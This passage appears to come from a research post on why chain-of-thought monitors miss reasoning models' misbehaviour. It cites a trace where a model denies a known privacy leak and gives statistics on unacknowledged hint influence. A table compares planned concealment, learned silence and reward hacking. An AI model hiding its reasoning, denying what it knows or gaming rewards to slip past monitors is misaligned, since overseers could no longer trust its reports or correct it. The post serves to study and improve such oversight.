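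The monitor's instructions can matter as much as its ability. In one published trace from the customer-support experiment, the obfuscating model notes that an internal report confirms a privacy leak, then reasons that the answer should be "no" because the company has published no advisory. A person reading this trace would probably suspect deception. But the prompt told the monitor not to flag a run merely because it mentioned policy or the lack of a public advisory. The monitor may therefore have missed some denials because it failed to use evidence in the trace. Rerunning it on the same traces with a differently worded prompt would show how many.

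Having a monitor read a different part of a model's output can show where the evidence is. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied misleading hints in open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence, a monitor that read only the answer would have missed the acknowledgement. In 11.8% of all the cases where the hint had an influence, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it, so switching the monitor from the answer to the reasoning can't help.

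Comparisons between models can also confuse differences between the agents with differences in what the monitor can read. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested seven models. The monitor read the full reasoning of four, but only summaries for the three Claude models, because their developer gives outside users nothing else. A lower score for Claude could come from its reasoning or from the summaries. Summarising the other models' traces in a similar way and running the monitor again would help separate these causes.

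### What each explanation predicts

The predictions in the table are inferences from these experiments, none of which ran all the tests on a single model. "Learned silence" means the model has learned in training to leave out reasons it still uses, without any plan to deceive. The monitoring column assumes the model believes the prompt.

Some causes can still be impossible to tell apart after every test. Planned concealment and learned silence look alike if training has tied the silence to mentions of a monitor. Learned silence and a routine hack look alike if the hack is so simple that the model never needs to write about it. Shorter reasoning can look like either of these two for the same reason.

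| Explanation | Independent labels | Act without a trace | Retrain for informative traces | Ask follow-up questions | Change the monitor, same runs | Tell the model nobody is monitoring | May remain indistinguishable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned concealment | Hacks continue | Complex hacks stop | Reasons may appear | Denials likely | Little change | More disclosure | Learned silence |
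| Learned silence | Hacks continue | Complex hacks stop | Reasons appear | Reasons may appear | Little change | Usually no change | Planned concealment; routine hack; shorter reasoning |
| Routine hack | Hacks continue | Hacks continue | A new account may appear | The model may work it out from its actions | Little change | No change | Learned silence; shorter reasoning |
| Shorter reasoning | Hacks continue | Complex hacks stop | Reasons appear as traces grow | Reasons appear | Little change | No change | Learned silence; routine hack |
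| Subtle hacks have gone | Fewer hacks | Few hacks | Little to restore | Little to admit | Old monitors also show a small gap | No change | None |
| Action-only monitor has improved | Hacks continue | Same as before training | Little to restore | Same as before training | Old action-only monitor restores the gap | No change | None |
| Monitor misreads the trace | Hacks continue | Same as before training | Recall may rise | Clearer evidence may appear | Better monitor restores recall | No change | None, if a better monitor is available |
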